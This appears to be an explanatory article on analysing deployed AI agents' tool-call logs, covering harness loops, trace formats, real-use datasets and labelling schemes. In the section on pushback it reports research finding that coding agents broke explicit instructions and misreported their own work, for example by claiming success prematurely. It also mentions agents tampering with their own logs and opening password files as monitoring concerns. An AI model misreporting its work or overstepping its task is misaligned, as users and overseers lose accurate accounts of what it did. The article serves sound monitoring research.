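# Analysing the Logged Actions of Deployed AI Agents

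## What an agent's log records

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a file reader, a search function, a command line or a program that sends email. The model can act on the world only through these tools, and the software around it usually logs each request, so the log lists the agent's actions in order. Analysts count which actions follow which, fit statistical models to the sequences, and compare thousands of attempts to find patterns that nobody would notice in a single attempt.

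Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* for studying what agents do in practice as well as what models can do in principle. An agent combines a model with memory, planning and tools, and it responds to feedback as it works, so its behaviour depends on more than the model's internals. Logs are the most direct evidence of what agents do in practice, but they are incomplete, and the missing parts vary by product.

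### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions and tools, manages the text given to the model, and applies the rules for stopping. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model reads, from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user or makes a tool call, which is a single logged request to do something outside the model, such as read a file or run a command. The harness executes the call, appends the result (the observation) to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without making another call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

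Codex sends the whole conversation with every query because no memory carries over between requests. An observation at one step can therefore affect a later step only if the harness keeps it, or some trace of it, in the prompt. A log thus describes the model and the harness together. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, likewise says that evaluating "an agent" tests both together. The same model may behave quite differently in a different harness.

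A run, also called a trajectory, trace or transcript, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. A session is a stretch of real use by one user, and may include several tasks and many user messages. A deployed agent does real work for users, whereas an agent on a benchmark works through a fixed set of test tasks. In most benchmark runs, no person interrupts, the task has a defined end, and a marking program determines whether the agent succeeded. Often none of these conditions holds for deployed agents, but much of the published research uses benchmark runs.

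### A log of twelve calls

The log below is invented. A user has asked a coding agent to repair a failing test in a small shop program.

| Call | Time | Tool | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:04 | search | "discount" | matches in cart.py, pricing.py, test_cart.py |
| 2 | 10:00:09 | read | cart.py | 112 lines |
| 3 | 10:00:15 | read | test_cart.py | 64 lines |
| 4 | 10:00:31 | edit | cart.py: round the total | saved |
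| 5 | 10:00:36 | test | test_cart.py | 1 of 8 tests fails |
| 6 | 10:00:52 | edit | cart.py: round each item too | saved |
| 7 | 10:00:57 | test | test_cart.py | 2 of 8 tests fail |
| 8 | 10:01:06 | read | pricing.py | 48 lines |
| 9 | 10:01:27 | edit | pricing.py: apply discount before tax | saved |
| 10 | 10:01:32 | test | test_cart.py | 1 of 8 tests fails |
| 11 | 10:01:49 | edit | cart.py: stop rounding each item | saved |
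| 12 | 10:01:54 | test | test_cart.py | all 8 tests pass |

Real logs are less tidy than this table. Codex stores a call and its observation as separate items with a shared identifier, so an analyst has to join them to get one row. Tool names can also be too general to show what a call did. In Bolin's example, the agent reads a file through a tool named "shell", and it could run a test through the same tool. The third column might then hold "shell" many times, and the analyst would have to sort the calls into categories such as read and test as a separate step.

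The table also doesn't record the outcome, which Anthropic distinguishes from the transcript and defines as the final state of the environment. If an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Call 12 shows that eight tests passed, but this doesn't establish that the shop now charges its customers correctly. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how good the tests are.

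### How much an analyst can see

If an analyst receives the twelve calls one at a time, mixed with calls from other agents and with nothing to link them, the analyst can still count four edits, four tests, three reads and one search. But the analyst cannot tell what order the agent made them in, and so cannot see that it ran a test after every edit.

Anthropic was in roughly this position with its public API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 998,481 tool calls from that traffic. Anthropic had the context for each call, including the instructions and the preceding conversation, but no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions. Sampling by call also over-represents long jobs. The invented run would add twelve calls to the pool, while an agent that finishes after a single call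 would add one. Such traffic also includes evaluations, which Anthropic could not distinguish from work for users, and it believed that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests.

Logs of whole sessions preserve the order and timing of an agent's actions. Anthropic has these logs for Claude Code, its own coding agent, so it could measure how long the agent works before it stops and what prompts users to interrupt. In a later report, the company analysed about 400,000 such sessions. These logs cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Analysts also have to divide sessions into segments before they can compare runs. In Codex, every turn ends with a message to the user, but that message may be a question about the task, so the end of a turn is not always the end of a task.

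The most complete logs also include the written reasoning that many models produce before they request a tool call. A team that runs its own tests can often keep all of this reasoning, and Anthropic includes it in its definition of a transcript. An outside analyst of a deployed agent may get only a summary of it.

### The common trace format

OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software reports its own activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. Spans can nest, so a run forms a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for agent operations, including `invoke_agent` for the work of an agent, `chat` for a query to a model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. Under these conventions, the invented run would be one `invoke_agent` span containing twelve `execute_tool`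 spans and, if the model requested one tool call at a time, thirteen `chat` spans, one before each tool call and one for the closing message.

Sequence analysis depends most on which fields a log includes, and several may be omitted. The conventions call for a conversation identifier, which ties the steps of a session together, only when the recording software has one available. Without it or some substitute, the analyst can study only isolated calls. The messages sent to and from the model are optional because they are likely to contain personal information, and the recording software may cut them short. The list of tools open to the agent is also optional, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording it by default because it can be large. Its absence is easy to overlook, but if an agent never searches the web, an analyst without the list cannot tell whether the agent had a search tool and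 did not use it, or had none.

The format is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Vendors use different names for the same operation. *AI agent observability*, a guide from the monitoring company Sentry, uses `gen_ai.request` for a query to a model, where the conventions use `chat`. Anyone merging logs from two products will probably need to translate the labels first, so that a difference in labelling doesn't look like a difference in behaviour.

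### What logs leave out

Some information is missing from logs because of how logging is set up. Claude Code can export its records through OpenTelemetry, and Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists five kinds of event: requests to the model, errors in those requests, user prompts, tool results, and decisions on whether to allow a tool call (with a note of whether the user or an automatic rule approved it). The export is off by default, and when turned on, it still hides prompts and tool arguments unless the settings are changed. If the argument column were blank, the invented log would still show four edits, but it would not show that three of them changed the same file, or that the third edit changed a different file, which the agent had just read.

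Other material is in the log but unreadable. Codex logs the model's reasoning as a short summary next to an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt but the user's computer cannot. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. Bolin calls this compaction. A harness that logs calls as they happen may still hold every earlier row, but the analyst can no longer tell what text the model had available when it made the next call. If an agent reads the same file before and after compaction, it may have been repeating work unnecessarily, or it may have lost the contents and needed them again.

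Sub-agents, which are agents that the main agent gives part of the job, leave a different kind of gap in the log. Honeycomb, another monitoring company, advises developers to give each sub-agent its own name in the trace, because its display otherwise labels the work "Unknown". If a sub-agent had done the search and the two reads at the start of the invented run and nobody had logged its work, the main agent's log would begin with one hand-off followed by an edit. The agent would appear to have changed a file without looking at it.

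An agent's log does not record what the user does elsewhere. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 real interruptions of Claude Code by the user's reason for interrupting. In 7% of cases, users had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program by hand or deploying it. The work then continued outside the log. A session that ends with an edit and no test is therefore weak evidence that nobody tested the edit. Similarly, a public API customer's staff may check everything an agent produces, in a system that Anthropic cannot observe.

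Few systems protect the log itself. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering. This hardly matters for a study of ordinary habits, but it matters a good deal if the log is to serve as evidence in a dispute or if the agent can write to its own log files.

### The status of written reasoning

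The reasoning a model writes before a call may not explain why the agent made that call. Suppose that just before call 8, which read pricing.py, the agent had written that the fault was probably in that file. The call would be consistent with that reasoning, but equally consistent with an instruction in the harness to open every related file after two failed tests. Given such an instruction, the agent might have opened pricing.py whatever it had written.

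Nothing in the agent loop shows which of these is right. The model produces both the reasoning and the call, and the harness executes the call without checking that the two agree. The reasoning can affect later steps, because Codex includes it in the next prompt. One way to investigate how much it affected a given call is to rerun the step with the sentence changed or removed and see whether the call changes, but a log of a finished run does not contain that comparison.

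Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between what happened in a run, what influenced the result, and what evidence supports that result. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action but is not evidence for anything. Written reasoning belongs first of all under what happened, because it is text that the model produced at a known time. An analyst can use it to measure how often the agent does what it has just announced, or whether expressions of doubt precede a change of approach. If the log holds only a summary of the reasoning, these measurements describe the summary and miss whatever it left out.

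### The questions the analysis serves

An OpenAI guide for developers describes the aim as reducing thousands of agent events to a few patterns that both engineers and managers can understand. The most basic patterns are things the agent usually does. In the invented run, a test follows each of the four edits, but it takes many runs to show whether the agent does this habitually or only happened to do it on this task.

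A second use is to notice when an agent is stuck, ideally before it has spent much time and money. Calls 4 to 7 of the invented log run edit, test, edit, test, and the number of failing tests rises from one to two. Calls 9 to 12 use the same sequence of tools but end with every test passing. A reader can tell the two stretches apart, at least in hindsight, from the test results but not from the tool names, which is one reason to log more than the names.

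Operators also want to know whether an agent has changed, for instance after a new model version or a revision of the harness's instructions. This requires comparing periods, and the comparison is unreliable if the users or their tasks changed at the same time. Finally, operators want to know whether a particular run is abnormal, as when a coding agent asked to fix a failing test starts opening password files. Some actions are alarming in any setting, but most are odd only compared with what the same agent ordinarily does on similar work, so checking for abnormal runs depends on a good, current answer to the first question.

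## What logs from real use contain

Analysts need logs of many people's ordinary work to learn what agents usually do, and most of these logs belong to the companies that run the agents. Anthropic's autonomy study used the company's API traffic and Claude Code sessions. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a week of traffic from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which runs inside two Microsoft code editors.

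Outside researchers depend on logs that developers share. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from public GitHub repositories whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that stores an agent's log alongside the code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines an early release of SWE-chat with chat histories that another tool, SpecStory, had saved in public repositories. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Washington, published logs of their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex.

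| Source | Period | Size | Unit of analysis | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomy study | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 998,481 API tool calls, plus Claude Code sessions | Single call (API); turn (Claude Code) | Users of other companies' models; uses too rare to pass a privacy threshold |
| Anthropic, session study | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people | Session | Automated runs; people using Claude Code through other companies' editors |
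| Liu and colleagues | First week of June 2026 | 13.5 million sessions, 3.2 million users, 775 million tool calls | Step, turn and session | Users outside the US; users of other products |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | Almost 18,000 sessions, 707 repositories, 2 million tool calls | Session, turn and saved code change | Developers of private code; users who abandoned the agent's work |
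| Tang and colleagues | September 2024 to April 2026 | 20,574 sessions, 1,639 repositories | Episode of visible friction | Developers who don't publish their chats; users who fix mistakes silently |
| Zhu and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 4,265 sessions, 43 developers, 432,510 tool calls | Model query with its tool calls | Everyone outside the group |

All six record real use, but some overlap. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, and the two Anthropic studies draw on the same product in overlapping months. Agreement between overlapping sources is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate samples.

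### Many customers or whole sessions

Anthropic presents its two sources, API traffic and Claude Code sessions, as a trade-off between breadth and depth. The API traffic comes from thousands of customers, so it includes calls from agents that retrieve patients' medical records, trade cryptocurrency and send meeting reminders. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But the calls can't be linked to each other, so an analyst who sees that an agent opened a medical record can't tell whether it had checked the patient's identity first. An analyst could answer that kind of question from Claude Code's whole sessions, but almost only for programming.

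The Copilot traces link each call to its session and user through anonymous identifiers, but Microsoft collected no prompts, tool arguments or outputs. Liu and colleagues can therefore see that a command failed and the agent tried again, without knowing what the command was.

Sampling by call favours long jobs. In the Copilot data, the harness compacted the conversation at least once in 7.8% of sessions, but those sessions contained 38.9% of tool calls. Their share of a random sample of calls would therefore be about five times their share of a random sample of sessions.

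### How long agents work unattended

The usual measure is the turn, which begins when a user sends a message and ends when the agent stops to reply or the user interrupts. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds in Anthropic's Claude Code data, 20 seconds for the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, 38 seconds in TraceLab and 63 seconds for Copilot. The differences between these figures are hard to interpret because they come from different products and groups of users.

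A few turns are much longer. In SWE-chat, one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes, and Anthropic's equivalent figure had risen above 45 minutes by early January 2026. Averages are misleading when the spread is this wide. Copilot's turns had a mean length of 396 seconds, but nine out of ten were shorter than that.

Counts of actions are similarly skewed. In TraceLab, the median turn contained two tool calls and the mean was almost eleven. Anthropic's session study found about ten actions per user prompt on average, but in about 2% of sessions the average exceeded 100.

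How much an agent does before it stops depends partly on the user. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task, and a novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, compared with twelve for an expert's. Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic's researchers controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41% more actions, whereas the raw number more than doubles.

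The same study separated planning decisions, about what to do, from decisions about how to do it. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the others. In sessions where Claude made most of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with eight where users kept control of the details.

Session length is a poor measure of the agent's work. In TraceLab, agents spent 92% of total session time waiting for a person, largely because people left sessions open for hours or days. When Zhu and colleagues capped each pause at one hour, waiting still took up 64% of the time.

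### Which tools agents use

Agents seem to differ considerably in how often they use each tool. Copilot's most common action was reading a file, at 35% of calls, followed by running a command at 17%. In SWE-chat, shell commands made up more than 45% of calls, while reads and edits made up about 14% each. In TraceLab, 65% of Codex's calls ran a command, and another 22% sent input to a running command or waited for it to finish.

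Much of this difference is due to the tools that each harness provides. Copilot has a dedicated tool for reading files, whereas Codex reads them through the command line, so its log records each read as a command. The figures therefore don't show that Copilot reads more than Codex does. SWE-chat's breakdown is more detailed because Baumann and colleagues had the text of the commands and could separate file operations such as listing a folder (12% of all calls) from version control (10%) and from building or running programs (6%).

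Even with tool names alone, Liu and colleagues could group Copilot's turns by the tools involved, the number of model queries and signs of failure:

- 31% were long stretches of mostly reading
- 20% used no tools
- 19% alternated between reading, editing and building
- 13% were shorter turns, also dominated by reading
- 9% were long loops of failures and retries, with a median of 36 model queries
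- 8% consisted mainly of running commands

Reads and searches almost always succeeded, but the success rate for running commands, building programs and one of the editing tools fell to roughly 73%. A failed call isn't necessarily a mistake by the agent, because a failed build often produces the error message the agent needs to find a fault.

### Interruptions and pushback

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that newer users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt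 harder tasks, which need more human input.

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In SWE-chat, the call Claude Code uses to leave planning mode made up only 0.1% of all calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often read the finished plan and redirect the agent before it changes any code.

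The two sources differ on how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic reported that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They call the difference surprising and don't explain it. It may depend on what counts as a clarification, since their example is a call to a dedicated question tool, and an agent can also end its turn with a question in ordinary text.

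Users push back far more often than they interrupt. According to Baumann and colleagues, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and adding interruptions brings the total to 50.2%. Pushback includes users changing their minds, so these figures are not error rates. The labels are also imprecise. The small language model that assigned them matched human labels 79% of the time on a simple yes-or-no judgement of pushback. The best model tested reached 83%, but cost too much to run on every prompt.

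Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly resisted or corrected something the agent had done. Each episode could have more than one label. In 38%, the agent had broken an explicit instruction; in 27%, it had misread what the developer wanted; and in 23%, it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Broken instructions were more common in command-line agents (49% of episodes) than in agents built into an editor (32%).

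The finding that 91% of visible resolutions required an explicit correction partly reflects how episodes were selected. An episode enters the data only if the developer objects, so the data exclude mistakes that an agent notices and repairs before the developer says anything.

### How much of the code survives

SWE-chat links each session to its commits, the changes that developers save to a project's permanent history. Baumann and colleagues replay the agent's edits in order, tag every line by who wrote it, and compare the result with what the developer committed. They then calculate two rates:

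- **Coding efficiency** is the number of agent-written lines in the commit divided by all the lines the agent ever wrote, including those it later replaced.
- **Code survival rate** is the same number divided by the agent-written lines still present when the agent finished.

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones, and the developer commits 72 of the 100 lines that remain. Coding efficiency is 72 of the 120 lines written, or 60%, and the survival rate is 72 of the 100 remaining lines, or 72%. In the September 2026 release, overall efficiency was 59.4% and overall survival was 65.4%. The widely quoted "59% of code survives" is therefore the efficiency figure, which also counts lines the agent itself replaced as waste.

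Both rates were calculated from the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to commits. Rejected code could survive if a developer moved or rewrote it, but this seems uncommon. In a manual check of 100 deletions of agent-written code, the deleted code was entirely absent from the commit in 92 cases.

Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the first release, in April, and later rose. Baumann and colleagues do not say what caused the rise, but they report that the data also changed. The number of sessions more than tripled, repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The kind of session may also have changed. Tang and colleagues describe the first release as having about 60 tool calls per session, while the September release has about 110.

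One possible explanation for the increase is that sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code became more common during 2026. Their coding efficiency was 65.0%, against 55.9% for sessions in which the person and the agent both contributed. At those rates, even a complete switch from shared to agent-only coding would raise the overall figure by just 9 points, but it rose by 15. The rest could reflect better agents, less demanding users or different projects, and the published totals cannot separate these. The increase also does not measure the progress of a fixed group of developers.

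### Labels made without reading the sessions

Logs record tool names and times directly, but whether a session succeeded and what the user was trying to do are matters of judgement. A model, rather than Anthropic's researchers, reads each customer transcript and answers a set question, such as which of nine kinds of work best describes the session. The researchers see only totals that cover a minimum number of distinct users. This protects individuals but hides behaviour that occurs in only a few customers' agents, which could be what someone looking for abnormal runs wants to find.

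For the session study, Anthropic compared some of these labels with telemetry, the measurements that Claude Code records automatically. The telemetry shows whether a session added or deleted any lines of code, without relying on a model to read the transcript. It showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence that the model can recognise coding work, but it does not show how many coding sessions the model put in other categories, and it is weak evidence of how well the model makes harder judgements, such as the user's expertise. For those, Anthropic also compared the labels with a stronger model's. The two models agreed on the majority of sessions, but both can make the same mistake.

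Researchers in the autonomy study checked Claude's labels by hand where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when there was none. Because these errors inflate the count, Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, including the finding that 73% of API calls appeared to have a person in the loop.

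Errors in a model's analysis of logs are much easier to find when the logs are public and researchers can read the sessions themselves. Tang and colleagues had a model extract possible episodes of friction, read 100 of them, and found two recurring faults. The model had flagged behaviour as wrong when the developer had not complained, and it had blamed the agent for things that depended on files missing from the log. A second pass by a model discarded 46% of the extracted records. Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine.

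### What each collection represents

None of these collections is a random sample of agents' work, and each is selective in a different way. SWE-chat covers people who write public code and agreed to share their logs, probably a small minority of agent users. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for signs of coding agents, such as an agent credited as co-author of a change, and estimated that 16% to 23% of them had adopted one. Even 16% is about 20,000 projects, while SWE-chat has 707.

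About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from one repository, Entire's own, and this can affect specific findings. Work on version-control records has one of the highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74%, but 61% of the prompts on that topic come from Entire's repository. The high rate may reflect the difficulty of one company's project more than a general weakness of agents.

SWE-chat also leaves out sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent produced, because these have no commit and so no log in the collection. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded failures made up 20% of all sessions, the true average would be about 59.

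TraceLab does not have this filter, because Claude Code and Codex save their logs by default whether or not the work succeeds. But its logs come from 43 developers who mostly do research on computer systems. A few very long sessions also account for much of its totals, since the average session has 101 tool calls and the median 25.

The Copilot data has far more users, but it covers one product in one country for one week. Weekend sessions that week were fewer and longer, so the averages depend on which days are included. Averages over turns also give more weight to heavy users than averages over users do. The largest group, 42% of users, mostly had the agent read and search code, and typically made six requests in the week. Another 30% had it read, edit and run code, and typically made 50.

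A larger gap is work other than programming, since all these collections except Anthropic's API calls come from coding agents. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 24 hours of logs from three deployed applications. One of them, an agent that answers questions by searching, had 141,376 sessions, four times as many as the coding agent. Habits such as running a test after an edit have no obvious counterpart in that work.

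## Sorting tool calls into categories

Two agents fixing different bugs hardly ever make the same tool call. One might edit cart.py and the other parser.py, and even two edits to the same file usually insert different text. If analysts compare calls in full, almost every call is unique, so they find few repeated sequences to count. They therefore replace each call with a category, such as read or edit, and study the sequence of categories.

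This replacement is a function. The analyst chooses a finite set of labels *A* and a rule φ that gives each logged event *m* one label from *A*. A run with events *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₜ then becomes the string φ(*m*₁) φ(*m*₂) … φ(*m*ₜ). Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, define the mapping this way for twelve public datasets, mostly of benchmark runs, with between 6 and 42 labels each. For the invented log of twelve calls, four labels are enough: S for search, R for read, E for edit and T for test. The run becomes:

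S R R E T E T R E T E T

An analyst can compare this string with one from any other repair and can also see immediately that a test follows every edit. The string leaves out file names, times and test results. A different φ would produce a different string from the same log, so any pattern in the string depends on both φ and the agent.

A function φ can only use what the log contains. The Copilot traces lack tool arguments, so φ can't separate a command that runs tests from one that lists a folder. With fuller logs, φ can also use the arguments, the result, earlier calls or the model's written reasoning.

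### Fixed rules

The simplest φ is a set of rules in code, such as "if the command starts with grep, label it search". Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, applied rules of this kind to 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Their scheme has 13 labels:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Locate | browse a whole file (Lb); read a chosen part (Lt); search |
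| Patch | clean edit (P); edit that gives a syntax error (Ps); edit that gives an import error (Pi); further edit to the same file (Pr) |
| Validate | test passes (Vp); test fails (Vf); runtime error (Ve); script that reproduces the bug (Vr) |
| Other | set up the environment (E); anything else (G) |

Two earlier schemes, one with eight action types and one with four, recorded only what the agent did. Mehtiyev and Assunção contrast these with their own, which also uses the tool's response. Under the 13 labels, the invented run becomes search, Lb, Lb, P, Vf, Pr, Vf, Lb, P, Vf, Pr, Vp. Calls 4 to 7 and calls 9 to 12 have the same tool names, but they are now labelled P Vf Pr Vf and P Vf Pr Vp. The labels still don't show that the second edit made things worse, because one failing test and two failing tests are both Vf.

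Fixed rules take little compute, can be inspected and give the same result every time. But someone has to write them for each log format, and the results depend on how much effort that person puts in. For one coding dataset, Cho and colleagues labelled each call with the name of the function, so everything the agent ran through the shell tool is labelled "bash". For another, they parsed the commands and sorted them into types such as search, navigate, edit and execute. Rules can also miss cases their author did not foresee. Mehtiyev and Assunção identify bug-reproducing scripts by file names such as `reproduce_*.py`, and a rule like that could miss the same script if it were named `check_total.py`.

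### A general taxonomy

A language model can apply categories that would be hard to write as rules. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY for this purpose. It has ten groups: grounding (exchanging information with users, tools and surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning, and memory. These divide into 46 sub-actions, which divide further into 120 categories. The researchers started from an existing theory of how language agents are organised, then revised the list using 565 sentences from research papers describing what agents did. A language model proposed a category for each sentence, and six of the researchers reviewed the proposals.

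To label a run, the model divides each turn into observation, written thought and action, then picks out phrases that indicate some behaviour and labels each one, so a single turn can receive several labels. In a benchmark run that Gao and colleagues examine closely, ten turns received 33 labels. An analyst who wants a sequence with one label per tool call must choose which labels to keep.

Act-ONOMY's labels also cover behaviour that leaves no tool call. In one benchmark run, a coding agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it could not run a Django server, and submitted the changes anyway. Rules based on tool calls would show only that the agent submitted without testing, while Act-ONOMY also has labels for its plan to verify the changes and its admission that it couldn't. But these labels describe what the agent wrote, and an agent's written reasoning may not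 be why it acted.

Dependence on text also makes agents harder to compare. Gao and colleagues labelled 100 benchmark runs each from SWE-agent and HyperAgent, two systems that repair code. Executing accounted for 29.5% of SWE-agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning accounted for 15.7% of SWE-agent's and 24.0% of HyperAgent's. HyperAgent may reason more, or its harness may cause more of its reasoning to appear in the log. The taxonomy may also reflect its origins in research papers, which tend to describe what an agent is designed to do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions can omit low-level behaviour visible only in the logs.

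### A list built from watching

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, often begin by watching a species and compiling an ethogram, a list of the things it repeatedly does. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) took this approach with agents they call Eko. They connected Claude Code to a body on a simulated island, told it to be curious but gave it no task, and left 13 copies running for 30 hours each. Their categories therefore describe what these agents did in the simulation, not ordinary work for users.

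Eko acts on the island through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Labelling by command would be easy but nearly useless, because an agent picks up and places blocks both to build a tower and to draw a butterfly on the ground. The researchers watched replays and listed the recurring activities. Their timeline scheme has 25 activity labels in five categories: building, ground patterns, sport, climbing and experiments. Each category includes an "other" label for activity that fits none of its specific labels. Three more labels cover work on the agent's own files, resting, and times when the model was unavailable.

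Some categories, such as resting, come from observation. Between activities, an agent sometimes answered the automatic request to continue with a single dot and did nothing on the island. A scheme that labels only tool calls would miss these rests because the agent made no call.

Claude Opus 4.7 then divided each transcript into spans and labelled them. It was told to judge the concrete behaviour rather than the agent's broader aim, use the most specific label that fitted, and merge anything shorter than five minutes into a neighbouring activity. The five-minute minimum suits a 30-hour run but would erase the detail of most coding work. The whole invented run takes 110 seconds, so it would not get its own label.

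A list made this way contains only what the observers noticed. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list limits how much variety they can measure by counting distinct activities. For example, if an agent invented ten new sports, all ten would get the label "other sport".

### Calls that do not fit one label

Whoever builds the categories will meet calls that fit several of them. Consider this shell command:

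`grep -rl "discount" . | xargs sed -i 's/round/floor/' && pytest`

The command finds every file containing "discount", replaces the first "round" on each line with "floor", and then runs the tests. If φ must return one label, the analyst needs an order of precedence. Putting edit first is reasonable when studying what changed the code, but then an analysis of how often agents test their edits would miss this test. Splitting the command into S E T keeps all three parts but suggests that the agent saw the search results before it edited, although it wrote the whole command in advance. A compound label such as "search-edit-test" avoids both problems but adds a category that may occur only a few times.

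Sorting is also difficult when agents can perform the same action with different tools. An agent can search for "discount" with grep in a shell or with a dedicated search tool. Mehtiyev and Assunção give both searches the same label, which makes sense when comparing how agents investigate a bug. Labels based on function names would separate them, just as tool names separate Copilot's file reads from Codex's. Separate labels are useful, however, to a developer who wants to know whether agents use a new search tool or keep using grep.

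When an edit fails, the labeller has to decide whether to label the attempt or its result. The edit tool may fail to find the text to replace and leave the file unchanged, or it may save a change that breaks the program. In the 13-label scheme, an edit gets the label Ps only if the tool's response includes a syntax error. If the harness saves files without checking them, the same faulty edit wouldn't get that label, and the error would show up only when the agent ran something. Agents in different harnesses could therefore receive different labels for the same mistake.

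One alternative is to keep the label "edit" and record failure as a separate variable. Cho and colleagues similarly measure the error rate for each kind of action. This keeps the set of labels small, but the string alone no longer shows which edit failed.

### Agreement between labellers

When people or language models apply the labels, a basic check is to have two of them label the same events independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two labellers who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

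κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each labeller assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Suppose two people sort 100 shell commands into "exploring" and "checking". Each labels 80 as exploring and 20 as checking, and they agree on 88. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625. If each person had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 88 matches would give a kappa of 0.76.

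Gao and colleagues report agreement at each level of Act-ONOMY. The rows with three models use Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two labellers.

| Labellers | Material | 10 groups | 46 sub-actions | 120 finer categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 90 quotes from runs | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A person and each of three models | 36 quotes | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
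| Three models | 10 runs by a Claude model | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Three models | 10 runs by GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Two people agreed well on the ten groups, but they chose the same label from the finest categories for only 30% of quotes. The three models agreed with one another much more often at that level, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because each model agreed with a person about as rarely as two people agreed with each other. The models may share an interpretation of the definitions that people don't. For the runs by a Claude model, the figures also cover only the 523 phrases that all three models picked out, so they leave out disagreements about which phrases should be labelled.

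Clearer definitions can help people agree on labels. In an early trial on sentences from research papers, two of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.53 for groups and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then spent about an hour and a half discussing ambiguous definitions and wrote rules for the boundaries between categories. On 20 new sentences, they reached 0.87 and 0.72. But sentences in papers are probably easier to label than agents' logs, where human agreement on sub-actions was only 0.44.

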